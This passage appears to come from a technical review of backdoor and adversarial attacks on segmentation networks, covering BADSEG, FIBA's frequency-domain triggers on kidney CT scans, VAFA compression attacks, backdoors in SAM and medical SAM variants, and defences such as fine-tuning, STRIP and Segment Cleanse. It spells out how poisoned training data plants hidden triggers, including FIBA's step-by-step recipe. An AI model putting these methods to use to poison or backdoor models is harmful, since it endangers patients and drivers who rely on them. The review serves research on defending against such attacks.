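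They also measured how well the triggers blend in. All six attacks had a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 35 decibels, which means the poisoned image differs very little from the original when averaged over the whole picture. This mostly reflects how small the trigger is. A person looking at the car could still see a half-transparent circle on it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest printing the triggers as stickers for parked cars or road surfaces, but they tested them only digitally. Because IBA was much less effective outdoors, the success rates from these digital tests are probably an upper estimate of how well printed triggers would work.

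### Transformers

BADSEG also works on transformers. The table lists its ASR on BDD100K for three transformer backbones with the UPerNet design. ViT-B and DeiT-S let every image patch attend to every other patch, while Swin-T mainly limits attention to local windows.

| Attack | ViT-B | DeiT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 91.89% | 91.45% | 93.78% |
| Car to road | 92.47% | 90.39% | 94.86% |
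| Road to car | 97.12% | 96.78% | 98.23% |
| Sidewalk to road | 91.87% | 90.23% | 93.34% |
| Instance-level | 89.34% | 88.67% | 90.98% |
| Conditional | 90.67% | 90.12% | 92.21% |

CBA was between 61.98% and 64.89%, and PBA was above 60% in every test. Swin-T was slightly more vulnerable than the other two throughout. Zhang and colleagues think that a small local trigger stands out more in a network that processes the image in local windows, and is diluted when attention covers the whole image. This explanation is plausible but only weakly supported, since the gaps are only one to five points.

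Other attacks give less consistent results. Lan and colleagues found transformers easier to backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the basic IBA had an ASR of 63.47% on SegFormer and 27.65% on DeepLabV3. Brosch and Maag found the reverse at a rate of 10%. The two improved versions of IBA reached 88.56% and 97.41% on DeepLabV3+ but less than 30% on SegFormer. Part of the reason may be that Lan and colleagues used the smallest version of SegFormer, while Brosch and Maag used the largest. There is no good evidence that transformers as a group are safer or less safe than convolutional networks.

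### Backdoors in the Segment Anything Model

A backdoor can get into the Segment Anything Model when someone adapts the public model with poisoned data from elsewhere. Because SAM assigns no classes, Zhang and colleagues keep BADSEG's surrogate network and trigger search but drop the choice of class pairs. They alter the training masks directly, with a different change for each of three attacks:

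- Mask distortion changes the shape, position or extent of the outline.
- Mask erasure removes the outline altogether.
- Mask injection adds an outline where there is no object.

The tests used a small version of SAM 2 and the LabPics dataset, which contains 2,187 photographs of chemistry experiments and everyday liquids, mostly in transparent vessels. The attack success rate was 91.34% for distortion, 90.82% for erasure and 91.66% for injection.

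These three rates are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues give a formula for ASR only for pixels with class labels. The erasure rate could be the share of the object's pixels that disappear from the mask, or the share of images in which the whole mask disappears. The distortion rate depends on how far an outline has to move before it counts as distorted. They specify neither, so a rate of 91% for masks does not mean the same thing as a rate of 91% for cars.

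They also say that the backdoored model remains useful, but they don't report SAM's accuracy on clean images, though they do for the other networks. The experiment makes it likely that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in SAM, but it doesn't establish how reliable such a backdoor is or whether a developer would notice the damage in ordinary use.

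## Frequency-domain attacks on medical image segmentation

Backdoor attacks on street-scene models mostly use triggers that a camera could see. A medical scan reaches the network as a file, so an attacker who can edit that file can spread a faint trigger over the whole image, for example by changing the amplitudes of its frequency components. Test-time attacks can also alter these components, and on abdominal CT scans they degrade segmentation more than ordinary pixel noise does.

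### Amplitude and phase

The Fourier transform rewrites a greyscale image as a sum of waves of brightness. Each wave is a set of soft stripes with its own direction and spacing. For an image of H × W pixels, the brightness at row h and column w is

x(h, w) = (1 / HW) · Σ A(m, n) · cos(2π(hm/H + wn/W) + P(m, n))

Here m and n are the numbers of full cycles that fit down and across the image. Values near zero give broad stripes (low frequencies), and larger values give finer stripes. The amplitude A is the strength of the wave, and the phase P sets where its bright stripes fall.

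The outline of an organ depends mainly on the phases of the image's component waves, because an edge appears where many waves line up. The amplitudes set how much contrast the image has at each scale. Combining the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another therefore gives a picture that looks mostly like the second.

### How FIBA builds its trigger

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) hides a backdoor trigger in the amplitudes of an image's frequency components. The attacker chooses an ordinary photograph as the trigger image and uses it for every poisoned scan, converting it to greyscale for CT scans.

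1. Apply the Fourier transform to the patient's scan and to the trigger image, and split each result into amplitudes and phases.
2. Select a block of the lowest frequencies. Inside it, replace each of the scan's amplitudes with a blend of the two: A′ = (1 − α) · A(scan) + α · A(trigger).
3. Leave the amplitudes outside the block as they were.
4. Combine the new amplitudes with the scan's own phases and transform back.

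For example, suppose one wave has an amplitude of 100 in the scan and 200 in the trigger image. With α = 0.2, the new amplitude is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. This makes the wave 20% stronger without moving its stripes.

A second setting, β, determines the size of the block. At the usual value of 0.1, the block holds about 4% of the waves. In an image 512 pixels wide, these are the waves with up to about 51 cycles across.

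The attack discards the photograph's phases, so no faint copy of the photograph appears in the poisoned scan. The attack only changes the shading slightly, in a way that all poisoned scans share and the network can learn to detect. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker applies the same steps to a new scan.

Feng and colleagues consider a hospital that gives patient data to an outside company for training, or that trains a model jointly with other institutions. FIBA requires poisoning a large share of the training data, which an outside company could do.

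### The kidney tumour test

The segmentation test used 210 annotated cases from KiTS-19. One network found the region around the kidneys, and a second separated kidney from tumour within it. The victim class was tumour and the target class was kidney, so the attack success rate (ASR) was the share of tumour pixels that the network labelled as kidney.

The researchers used a poisoning rate of 30% and three-fold cross-validation. They compared FIBA with three triggers from image classification. BadNet adds a white square of 6 by 6 pixels, Blended mixes in another picture at 15% strength, and WaNet slightly warps the image. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, in per cent.

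| Training data | Tumour IoU, clean scans | Tumour IoU, triggered scans | Kidney IoU, triggered scans | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 56.19 ± 2.02 | – | – | – |
| BadNet | 52.54 ± 5.08 | 34.43 ± 10.52 | 93.21 ± 1.52 | 58.99 ± 18.09 |
| Blended | 53.02 ± 3.08 | 21.57 ± 7.75 | 92.24 ± 1.12 | 67.60 ± 6.36 |
| WaNet | 53.06 ± 6.06 | 49.77 ± 6.69 | 93.57 ± 0.91 | 21.66 ± 10.24 |
| FIBA | 54.54 ± 2.34 | 21.02 ± 1.95 | 92.69 ± 1.17 | 71.44 ± 4.90 |

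FIBA cut the tumour IoU from 54.54% on clean scans to 21.02% on triggered ones, while the kidney score barely changed. The trigger may not account for all of the 71.44%, since a network with a tumour IoU of about 55% already misses many tumour pixels on clean scans.

FIBA's lead over Blended is 3.84 points, less than the standard deviation of either attack, so this test doesn't show that it is more effective. However, FIBA's results varied less, and its poisoned scans look more like the originals.

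Feng and colleagues argue that the older triggers do worse because they corrupt the meaning of individual pixels, while FIBA leaves the layout intact. Blended's results are hard to reconcile with that argument, because it overlays a second image on the entire scan and still performs almost as well as FIBA. BadNet may have done worse because its square trigger is so small, since very small triggers also failed in street scenes.

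Their explanation for WaNet is more specific. Warping shifts the image slightly but leaves the label map unchanged, so some pixels no longer match their labels. Classifiers don't have this problem, because a warped skin lesion keeps the same class label. The explanation is plausible for small tumours, but the kidney IoU was almost the same on warped scans (93.57%) as on clean ones (93.59%), so the warp can't have moved the outlines far. The network may just have failed to detect such a subtle trigger. Warping the label map together with the scan would distinguish between the two explanations.

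### How strong the trigger can be

A larger α makes the attack more effective and easier to see.

| α | Tumour IoU, clean scans | Tumour IoU, triggered scans | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.61 ± 4.27 | 31.23 ± 4.21 | 58.83 ± 3.15 |
| 0.2 | 54.54 ± 2.34 | 21.02 ± 1.95 | 71.44 ± 4.90 |
| 0.3 | 53.56 ± 3.32 | 15.32 ± 5.77 | 75.41 ± 5.68 |
| 0.4 | 52.50 ± 5.05 | 11.59 ± 3.49 | 78.21 ± 3.51 |

Feng and colleagues chose 0.2 for the main test because they could see abnormal shading in the CT images above that value. Most of the gain comes below it. The size of the frequency block made little difference, with ASR between 68.63% and 71.44% for the four values of β they tried.

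### Training against false triggers

A network that has learned to detect blended amplitudes may respond to the amplitudes of any photograph, not only the attacker's. Feng and colleagues call these other photographs pseudo triggers. To make the backdoor specific, they blend some training images with pseudo triggers and leave the labels correct. The network then has three kinds of example:

- clean images with correct labels
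- images with the real trigger and false labels
- images with a pseudo trigger and correct labels.

The training used 1,000 photographs as pseudo triggers. In a test on skin-lesion classification, it cut the success rate of pseudo triggers from 83.05% to 7.21%, while lowering the real trigger's success rate by only 0.36 points.

This precision requires the attacker to alter more training images. Pseudo triggers were added to as many images as the real trigger, so in the kidney test the attacker would alter about 60% of the training images. The stated poisoning rate of 30% counts only those with false labels.

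The tests against backdoor defences also used skin-lesion classification, where FIBA's ASR was 99.53%. The ASR stayed above 90% after the Fine-Pruning defence removed 80% of the neurons in a layer, and FIBA also evaded two detection methods, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. These results are little evidence about the kidney network, because the defences rely on signs such as an image whose single predicted label never changes, and a segmentation network does not predict a single label for an image.

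*FreqDoor* (2026) uses the same kind of trigger outside medical imaging, blending amplitudes and keeping the original phases. It targets vision-language models, which produce text.

### VAFA, an attack by compression

The Volumetric Adversarial Frequency Attack (VAFA) is the main test-time attack on the frequencies of medical scans. Hanif, Naseer and colleagues designed it for 3D scans, which are made of small cubes called voxels instead of pixels (*Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, 2023).

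VAFA uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the transform behind JPEG compression. Like the Fourier transform, it describes an image as a sum of waves, but each wave gets one ordinary number, with no separate phase. JPEG saves space by rounding these numbers coarsely. VAFA does the same, but chooses the rounding that most harms the network:

1. Divide the scan into cubes, for example 32 voxels on a side, and apply a 3D DCT to each.
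2. Divide each coefficient by its entry in a table q, round the result to a whole number and multiply by the same entry again.
3. Transform back, reassemble the scan and run the network on it.
4. Raise or lower each entry in the table, using the sign of its gradient, to increase the network's error and keep the scan looking similar to the original. Keep every entry between 1 and a limit q_max, and return to step 2.

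If the quantization table entry is 20, a coefficient of 47 is divided by 20 to give 2.35, rounded to 2, and multiplied back to 40. A coefficient of 7 becomes 0.35 and rounds to 0, which removes that frequency component. The attack therefore mainly removes information instead of adding noise. Its strength depends on q_max, which limits the rounding but not the change to each voxel, so the attack has no equivalent of PGD's ε.

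Hanif and colleagues tested VAFA on UNETR and UNETR++, which combine transformers with convolutions, using abdominal CT scans from the Synapse dataset. The table gives the mean Dice score, which includes the background class, and a score for how similar the attacked scan looks to the original, both in per cent. Each attack ran for 20 steps.

| Attack | UNETR, Dice | UNETR, similarity | UNETR++, Dice | UNETR++, similarity |
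|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | – | 84.7 | – |
| PGD, ε = 4 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 77.5 | 95.7 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 50.8 | 95.3 | 67.1 | 85.1 |
| VAFA, q_max = 20 | 32.2 | 97.5 | 45.3 | 94.2 |
| VAFA, q_max = 30 | 29.8 | 96.9 | 39.3 | 94.7 |

The stronger version of VAFA did far more damage than PGD at ε = 8, and its scans looked more like the originals.

Larger cubes make the attack much stronger. On UNETR with q_max = 20, Dice fell to 63.48% with cubes of 4 voxels on a side, 56.24% with 8, 41.30% with 16 and 32.40% with 32. Larger cubes allow the attack to alter components with longer wavelengths.

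Hanif and colleagues also argue that an attack on a 3D scan should use a 3D transform. Their attack reduced Dice to 52.54% when it used cubes of 8 voxels on a side, and to 61.66% when it treated each slice separately in squares of 8 by 8 pixels. But the cube holds eight times as many values as the square. A cube of 4 voxels on a side holds the same 64 values as the square and did no better, though it ran with slightly different settings. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the larger blocks rather than the third dimension.

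### Training on frequency attacks

The matching defence, VAFT, is adversarial training with VAFA as the inner attack. Its loss has three parts: the Dice loss on the clean scan, the Dice loss on the attacked scan, and the difference between the DCTs of the network's outputs for the two scans, which encourages the network to give the same output for both.

The next table compares Dice scores on Synapse, with PGD at ε = 4 and VAFA at q_max = 20.

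| Training | UNETR, clean | UNETR, PGD | UNETR, VAFA | UNETR++, clean | UNETR++, PGD | UNETR++, VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.3 | 62.7 | 32.2 | 84.7 | 77.5 | 45.3 |
| PGD | 73.47 | 65.53 | 42.47 | 75.43 | 67.81 | 38.22 |
| VAFT | 75.66 | 65.90 | 66.33 | 82.65 | 70.61 | 78.19 |

VAFT protects strongly against VAFA, while PGD training gives little or no protection. Hanif and colleagues conclude that VAFT makes a network robust to both kinds of attack. Their results support this only weakly for UNETR, whose score under PGD rose by about three points, and contradict it for UNETR++, whose score under PGD fell from 77.5% with normal training to 70.61% with VAFT.

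VAFT's protection against VAFA is uncertain because the test used the same attack as the training. VAFT also gives clean and attacked scans equal weight, and equal weighting failed under stronger attacks in street scenes.

### Which volumetric networks lose the most

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) compares six networks on four datasets. Two of the networks are convolutional, two use transformers, and two use Mamba, a newer design that relates distant parts of a scan with less computation than attention. BTCV and AbdomenCT-1k contain abdominal CT scans, ACDC contains heart MRI scans, and Hecktor contains CT and PET scans of head and neck tumours.

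The pixel attacks used a budget of 8/255, and VAFA used q_max = 30. The reported "attack success rate" is the average drop in Dice. The table gives this drop in points, averaged over the six networks.

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | CosPGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 21.86 | 41.31 | 41.33 | 56.17 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 27.97 | 47.89 | 47.07 | 58.71 |
| ACDC | 28.21 | 61.51 | 60.73 | 32.95 |
| Hecktor | 26.80 | 38.93 | 38.80 | 26.65 |

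VAFA was the strongest attack on abdominal organs, but PGD was much stronger on the heart scans and the tumours. Random noise lowered Dice by less than three points on every dataset.

CosPGD outperforms PGD on street scenes but not here, probably because all these attacks lower the Dice score directly instead of raising the cross-entropy. Badly misclassified voxels have little influence on the gradient of a Dice loss, so there is less for CosPGD's reweighting to correct.

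Malik and colleagues conclude that transformers are the most robust networks and Mamba networks are the most vulnerable. The next table shows their white-box results, averaged over all four attacks and datasets. The last column is the clean score minus the drop.

| Network | Design | Clean Dice | Average drop | Dice left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Convolutional | 77.99 | 42.54 | 35.45 |
| SegResNet | Convolutional | 81.53 | 47.03 | 34.50 |
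| UNETR | Transformer | 73.15 | 34.15 | 39.00 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer | 78.30 | 36.49 | 41.81 |
| UMamba-B | Mamba | 80.29 | 43.76 | 36.53 |
| UMamba-E | Mamba | 77.05 | 42.35 | 34.70 |

The transformers were the most robust, and the convolutional SegResNet had the largest drop. UNETR's drop was small partly because its clean score was low, and SwinUNETR kept more accuracy under attack. The other four networks ended within about two points of one another, so the white-box results give no good reason to single out Mamba as especially vulnerable.

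### Transfer between medical networks

Malik and colleagues also computed each perturbation on one network and tested it on the other five. SwinUNETR was usually the best surrogate. The table gives the average drop in Dice, in points, when the attacker used SwinUNETR.

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 5.40 | 3.47 | 47.73 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 8.73 | 5.55 | 50.18 |
| ACDC | 5.78 | 5.19 | 27.06 |
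| Hecktor | 16.11 | 15.94 | 9.25 |

On abdominal CT scans, VAFA perturbations harmed unknown networks nearly as much as the surrogate network they were made for. PGD perturbations were almost harmless to unknown networks, and Malik and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the surrogate. VAFA is therefore the more realistic threat to a hospital that keeps its network secret, at least for abdominal CT.

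VAFA may transfer so well because removing information from a scan impairs every network that needs that information. Comparing VAFA with ordinary compression of the same strength would show how much of the damage depends on using a surrogate's gradients to choose the rounding.

Mamba networks were the most vulnerable to transferred attacks. On BTCV, VAFA perturbations generated on the other five networks lowered Dice by an average of 55.2 points for UMamba-E and 25.5 points for UNETR.

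To find out which frequencies cause the damage, the researchers filtered each VAFA perturbation to keep only some of its frequencies. Low frequencies accounted for most of the drop in performance in every network, whereas earlier work on ordinary photographs had linked adversarial damage to high frequencies. The finding fits the effect of cube size in VAFA, since small cubes can't represent long, low-frequency waves.

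SAM-Med3D, a version of the Segment Anything Model for 3D scans, lost less accuracy under transferred attacks than the networks trained on single datasets. Malik and colleagues attribute this to its large and varied training set. But every perturbation in this test came from another network, so the result doesn't show how well SAM-Med3D would resist an attacker with access to the model's gradients.

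### Filtering out the fine detail

*Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) presents LNG-SWR, a defence based on the assumption that adversarial noise is mostly fine detail. It uses a wavelet transform to split an image into four half-size images, one containing the broad structure and the others containing horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The defence keeps the broad structure, discards the diagonal detail and learns how much of the horizontal and vertical detail to keep. It then rebuilds the image and feeds it to a U-Net together with the original. During training, it also adds small random noise inside the network.

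The tests used CT images of lung nodules from the LIDC-IDRI dataset. The attacks were PGD, with the perturbation limited either per pixel (L∞) or across the whole image (L2), and SSAH, which concentrates the perturbation in high frequencies. The table gives Dice scores as percentages.

| Network | Clean | L∞ | ℓ2 | SSAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 86.7 | 37.6 | 76.9 | 35.3 |
| LNG-SWR | 87.3 | 69.5 | 82.2 | 71.8 |
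| U-Net, adversarial training | – | 76.3 | 83.7 | – |
| LNG-SWR, adversarial training | – | 87.1 | 87.2 | – |

LNG-SWR helps against these attacks, but the wavelets contribute little of the gain. When Lu and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time on thyroid ultrasound images, Dice under the L∞ attack rose from 40.6% to 50.2% with a module that combines features at several scales, then to 62.8% with the training noise and to 65.4% with the wavelet step.

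In the last row of the table, adversarially trained LNG-SWR scored only 0.2 points lower under the L∞ attack than the version without that training scored on clean images. Such a small loss can mean that the attack failed to find the damaging perturbations. Lu and colleagues describe PGD's budget only as standard, which makes the result harder to judge. The tests also don't show how LNG-SWR would handle VAFA. VAFA does its damage at low frequencies, which the wavelet step preserves, so there is little reason to expect that step to protect against it.

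### Disturbing the phase

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, attack the phases that FIBA preserves. Their frequency attack adds random phase noise to a band of middle frequencies, which contain much of an ultrasound image's texture. They compare it with an attack that strengthens speckle, the natural grain of ultrasound, near the edge of the predicted nodule. Both black-box attacks try up to 500 altered versions of an image and use the network's output masks to find the most harmful one.

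On 31 nodules, the frequency attack lowered a U-Net's mean Dice from 0.76 to 0.65, and the speckle attack lowered it to 0.47. The frequency attack also changed the image more visibly, with a structural similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for speckle (1 means identical). One would expect a visible change from an attack on the phases, which carry the layout of the image.

Three simple defences, based on blurring or on averaging predictions over altered copies of the image, recovered 0.08 to 0.10 of Dice against the speckle attack. None significantly improved the result against the frequency attack. Dietrich and McShannon take this as a sign that frequency attacks are harder to remove. This is weak evidence, because the frequency attack had lowered Dice by only 0.11, and 31 images are too few to detect a small recovery. The attacker also didn't adapt to the defences, so even the gains against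 speckle may be overestimates.

Networks that accept a written description of the target are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports that FGSM and PGD lowered these networks' Dice and IoU scores on endoscopy, skin and heart-ultrasound images, and that larger perturbations did more damage.

### Backdoors in medical versions of SAM

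FIBA works on single-task networks but seems to fail on prompt-driven models. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested BadNet, Blended, WaNet and FIBA on SAM 2 and found these older attacks largely ineffective, with BadNet's ASR at only about 5%. They also found that clean and triggered frames moved the image encoder's weights in nearly the same direction during training, and that the model's attention stayed on the prompted object rather than the trigger.

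BadVSFM trains the model's encoder and decoder separately. It first trains the encoder to give every triggered frame the same internal features, while clean frames keep their usual ones. It then trains the decoder to turn the triggered features into an empty mask, whatever the prompt. With a Blended trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%, BadVSFM reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.3% with point prompts on the DAVIS videos. The attacker needs control of the training process, not just the data, and would publish the finished model for others to download.

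These results are hard to reconcile with BADSEG, which Zhang and colleagues used to plant backdoors in SAM 2 through poisoned data alone. BADSEG's optimised trigger, its use of still images or its undefined success rate for masks could explain the difference.

BadVSFM attacked five models, including MedSAM2, a medical version of SAM 2. But the test videos showed everyday scenes, so the results don't show how well the backdoor would work on medical scans.

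### A backdoor that proves ownership

*StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a medical SAM can learn a trigger from real scans, although it uses backdoors for a harmless purpose. The owner of a medical segmentation model plants a backdoor designed to leave the final mask unchanged, and later uses the trigger to show that a suspected copy is theirs.

A network that separates one organ from its background usually counts a pixel as organ when its predicted probability is above a threshold such as 0.5. StealthMark trains the network to give background pixels a probability of about 0.05 instead of 0 when the trigger is present. Both values are far below the threshold, so the mask stays the same. A simple classifier uses the probabilities to detect whether the trigger was present. The owner then presents the result as a QR code, using a tool that normally shows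 which parts of an image influenced a prediction.

Half of the training and test images contained a trigger. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for two of the four triggers. UK Biobank supplied the heart MRI scans, and PraNet is a set of colonoscopy images. MedSAM is SAM adapted to medical images.

| Network | Heart MRI, colour patch | Heart MRI, black edge | Colonoscopy, colour patch | Colonoscopy, black edge |
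|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnUNet | 97.91 | 98.11 | 88.78 | 61.34 |
| Swin-UNet | 100 | 99.96 | 82.37 | 58.14 |
| Trans-UNet | 94.57 | 99.11 | 61.20 | 51.77 |
| SAM | 98.65 | 99.80 | 98.16 | 76.74 |
| MedSAM | 100 | 100 | 99.14 | 74.85 |

The attack success rate (ASR) here seems to measure how often the classifier correctly judges whether an image contains the trigger. Half of the images contain triggers, so guessing would score about 50%, and some of the colonoscopy results are little better than that. ASR also falls to about chance when the background signal is too faint. On heart ultrasound, SAM's ASR was 99.50% with a background probability of 0.05, 81.51% with 0.02 and 50.70% with 0.001.

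Detection is difficult in colonoscopy because many images already have black borders, text or coloured patches. The black-edge detector gave false alarms on 43.45% of clean images with SAM and 55.94% with nnUNet. False alarm rates for text and patches were below 1% with SAM, but between 14.93% and 27.91% with nnUNet and Swin-UNet.

A false alarm with StealthMark does no clinical harm because the mask doesn't change, whereas an ordinary backdoor would produce a wrong mask. When Yu and colleagues planted an ordinary backdoor in SAM with a patch trigger, its Dice score on the colonoscopy images fell from 90.52% to 55.07%. With StealthMark, the score was 90.83%. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore needs a trigger that rarely occurs in real scans, which is the problem FIBA's pseudo triggers address.

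Someone who steals the model may try to remove the mark. Setting half of the weights to zero lowered SAM's ASR from 96.57% to 89.71% and nnUNet's from 88.78% to 80.61%. Retraining was more effective. Five rounds on a tenth of the clean training data lowered nnUNet's ASR to 74.19%. An easier way to defeat the check is to return only the final mask. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this hides the signal completely, but argue that medical services often provide probabilities because clinicians need them.

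## Defences against segmentation backdoors

A developer who suspects a backdoor can clean the training data, repair the trained network or screen the images it receives. Most defences researchers have tried on segmentation models come from image classification. They tend to work less well on segmentation because the attacker changes the labels in only part of each image. If the attacker relabels only the cars in a street scene, and cars fill 5% of the image, the other 95% of the label map is still correct and a statistic averaged over the whole image barely changes.

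### Retraining, pruning and unlearning

Fine-tuning continues training a suspect network on clean images, in the hope that the link between the trigger and the false label fades. In pruning, the defender runs the network on clean images and sets the least active channels (the separate feature maps a layer produces) to zero, on the theory that a backdoor uses channels that ordinary images leave inactive.

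Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) is applied during training. A trigger is usually easier to learn than a real object, so a classifier's loss falls unusually fast on poisoned images. ABL sets aside the images with the lowest losses and then trains the network to do worse on them, which should stop it from associating the trigger with the attacker's target label.

Zhang and colleagues tested these three defences and three detectors against their own BADSEG attacks and three older ones. The undefended results match those for a ConvNeXt-T network on BDD100K with a poisoning rate of 20%. They fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the clean data) and pruned only the last layer. The table gives ASR in per cent.

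| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning, 1% clean data | Fine-tuning, 5% | Fine-tuning, 10% | Pruning, 10% of channels | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBA | 18.15 | 17.92 | 16.54 | 14.23 | 17.45 | 15.89 |
| OFBA | 78.59 | 75.87 | 48.92 | 31.24 | 77.87 | 55.42 |
| IBA | 83.14 | 80.21 | 52.56 | 38.67 | 82.01 | 71.77 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 93.52 | 92.92 | 60.70 | 48.97 | 93.40 | 78.04 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 94.28 | 90.54 | 61.97 | 52.93 | 93.41 | 77.50 |
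| BADSEG, road to car | 98.35 | 97.56 | 72.34 | 58.12 | 97.98 | 89.62 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 93.15 | 91.87 | 68.45 | 56.34 | 94.65 | 90.85 |
| BADSEG, chosen cars to road | 90.76 | 89.23 | 65.12 | 51.78 | 89.34 | 82.34 |
| BADSEG, red cars to road | 92.04 | 90.67 | 67.23 | 53.89 | 90.89 | 85.67 |

Fine-tuning helped most, but about half of the pixels that BADSEG targeted still got the attacker's label. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them never directly trains the model to ignore it. The link between the trigger and the attacker's label weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

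How well fine-tuning works also depends on how the attacker poisoned the data. Lan and colleagues trained DeepLabV3 with 20% of the training set poisoned, then fine-tuned it on 10% of the clean Cityscapes images. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 93.04% to 7.70% for the basic influencer attack and from 96.75% to 29.48% with pixel random labelling, but only from 95.46% to 55.08% with nearest neighbour injection.

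A falling ASR can also mean that the defence has damaged the whole network. Zhang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy after fine-tuning, but Brosch and Maag do. When they fine-tuned DeepLabV3+ on 10% of the clean data, the ASR of BADSEG's car-to-road attack fell from 95.49% to 13.42%, but the average clean mIoU of their eight backdoored networks also fell, from 73.28% to 37.65%. With SegFormer, fine-tuning lowered clean mIoU by less than three points, but the ASR of the car-to-road attack fell only from 87.39% to 86.46%. The learning rate may matter as much as the amount of clean data, but these tests varied only the amount.

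ConSeg's natural trigger, a motorcycle, is especially hard to remove. Its ASR stayed above 80% after Abbasi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 20% of the clean data. This is surprising because ordinary street photographs show motorcycles near correctly labelled cars and riders, so fine-tuning on them should counteract the backdoor. Perhaps the network had learned to detect the edges of a pasted object.

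Pruning had little effect in these tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a segmentation network spreads the trigger's features over many positions and channels. Another likely reason is that the network must use its ordinary road features to label a car as road, and those channels are active on clean images. The tests removed at most 12% of the last layer's channels, so heavier pruning or pruning in earlier layers might still work.

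ABL is weak against segmentation backdoors because the loss for an image averages over all its pixels, most of which have correct labels even in a poisoned image. Zhang and colleagues found that the losses of clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily. They count HBA as an attack that ABL can mitigate, but HBA's ASR was only 18.15% before the defence. Brosch and Maag got much lower ASRs with ABL for some attacks, including 1.12% for ConSeg on DeepLabV3+, but the average clean mIoU fell to 40.97% on DeepLabV3+ and 22.50% on SegFormer.

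### Detecting images with a trigger

STRIP blends an incoming image with other photographs and measures the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. In a classifier, the trigger often forces the same label whatever the image is blended with, so the entropy stays low. Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIP to segmentation by combining the entropy at each pixel into one score per image. If every pixel has an entropy of 1.0 and the trigger lowers it to 0.2 on cars that fill 5% of the scene, the average falls only to 0.96.

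TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, to an image at increasing strength. A clean image's label tends to change at a similar strength under each kind, while a trigger may survive blur but fail under slight noise. For segmentation, Zhang and colleagues counted a prediction as changed when its mIoU with the original prediction fell below a threshold. This test is poorly suited to detecting a backdoor that affects one class, because a single class changes mIoU by only about five points and heavy blur can easily change it by more.

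Beatrix measures how strongly a network's internal features vary together and compares the result with that for clean images of the same class. A street scene contains many classes, so the researchers grouped images by the class that covers the most pixels, such as road. They also tried a version based on the car class.

The table gives the range of results across the nine attacks. Recall is the share of triggered images that the detector catches. AUC measures how well a detector's scores separate clean from triggered images, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

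| Detector | Clean and triggered images | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 250 each | 1.7–10.7% | 0.43–0.52 |
| TeCo, most sensitive threshold | 500 each | 11.8–38.3% | 0.48–0.61 |
| Beatrix, largest class | 100 each | 0–10% | 0.50–0.53 |
| Beatrix, car class | 100 each | 0–55% | 0.50–0.66 |

Beatrix detected 55% of the images with the sidewalk-to-road trigger and at most 20% of those with any other trigger. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the large area that the sidewalk-to-road attack changes, which shifts the features of the whole image.

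The AUC values may be too low, because the researchers seem to have computed each one from yes-or-no decisions at a single threshold. AUC should cover all possible thresholds, but TeCo's value for the car-to-road attack falls from 0.61 to 0.50 as the threshold rises, and Beatrix's AUC equals its accuracy in every test. However, a better threshold probably wouldn't make these versions of STRIP and TeCo effective, because their plotted scores overlap heavily.

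Better adaptations of classification defences might work on segmentation models. Abbasi and colleagues found that STRIP's entropy scores clearly separated clean images from those with IBA's trigger, but in the BADSEG benchmark STRIP caught only 4% of the IBA images. The two studies used different datasets, image sizes and victim classes, so STRIP's failure in one setting doesn't show that it would fail in others. An obvious next step would be to compute the score separately for each class or region, so that correctly labelled pixels elsewhere don't dilute a change in the victim class, such as cars.

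Even in the more favourable setting, STRIP classified at least 98% of ConSeg's triggered images as clean. ConSeg also evaded a detector that uses the discrete cosine transform to find unusual frequencies. That detector's accuracy averaged 87.35% on IBA but only 49.03% on ConSeg.

Abbasi and colleagues also asked three chatbots whether training images looked backdoored. ChatGPT flagged 80% of the IBA images, Copilot 60% and Gemini 100%, but none flagged any ConSeg images. The comparison includes no clean images, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

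### Reconstructing the trigger with Segment Cleanse

*Object-free backdoor attack and defense on semantic segmentation* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack, OFBA, and a defence, Segment Cleanse. The defence adapts Neural Cleanse, a method for classifiers that searches for a small pattern that pushes many images into one class, and treats a class as suspicious if the pattern it needs is unusually small. Segment Cleanse reconstructs possible triggers on objects, then retrains the network to remove the backdoor. It needs clean images, and Brosch and Maag gave it 1,000.

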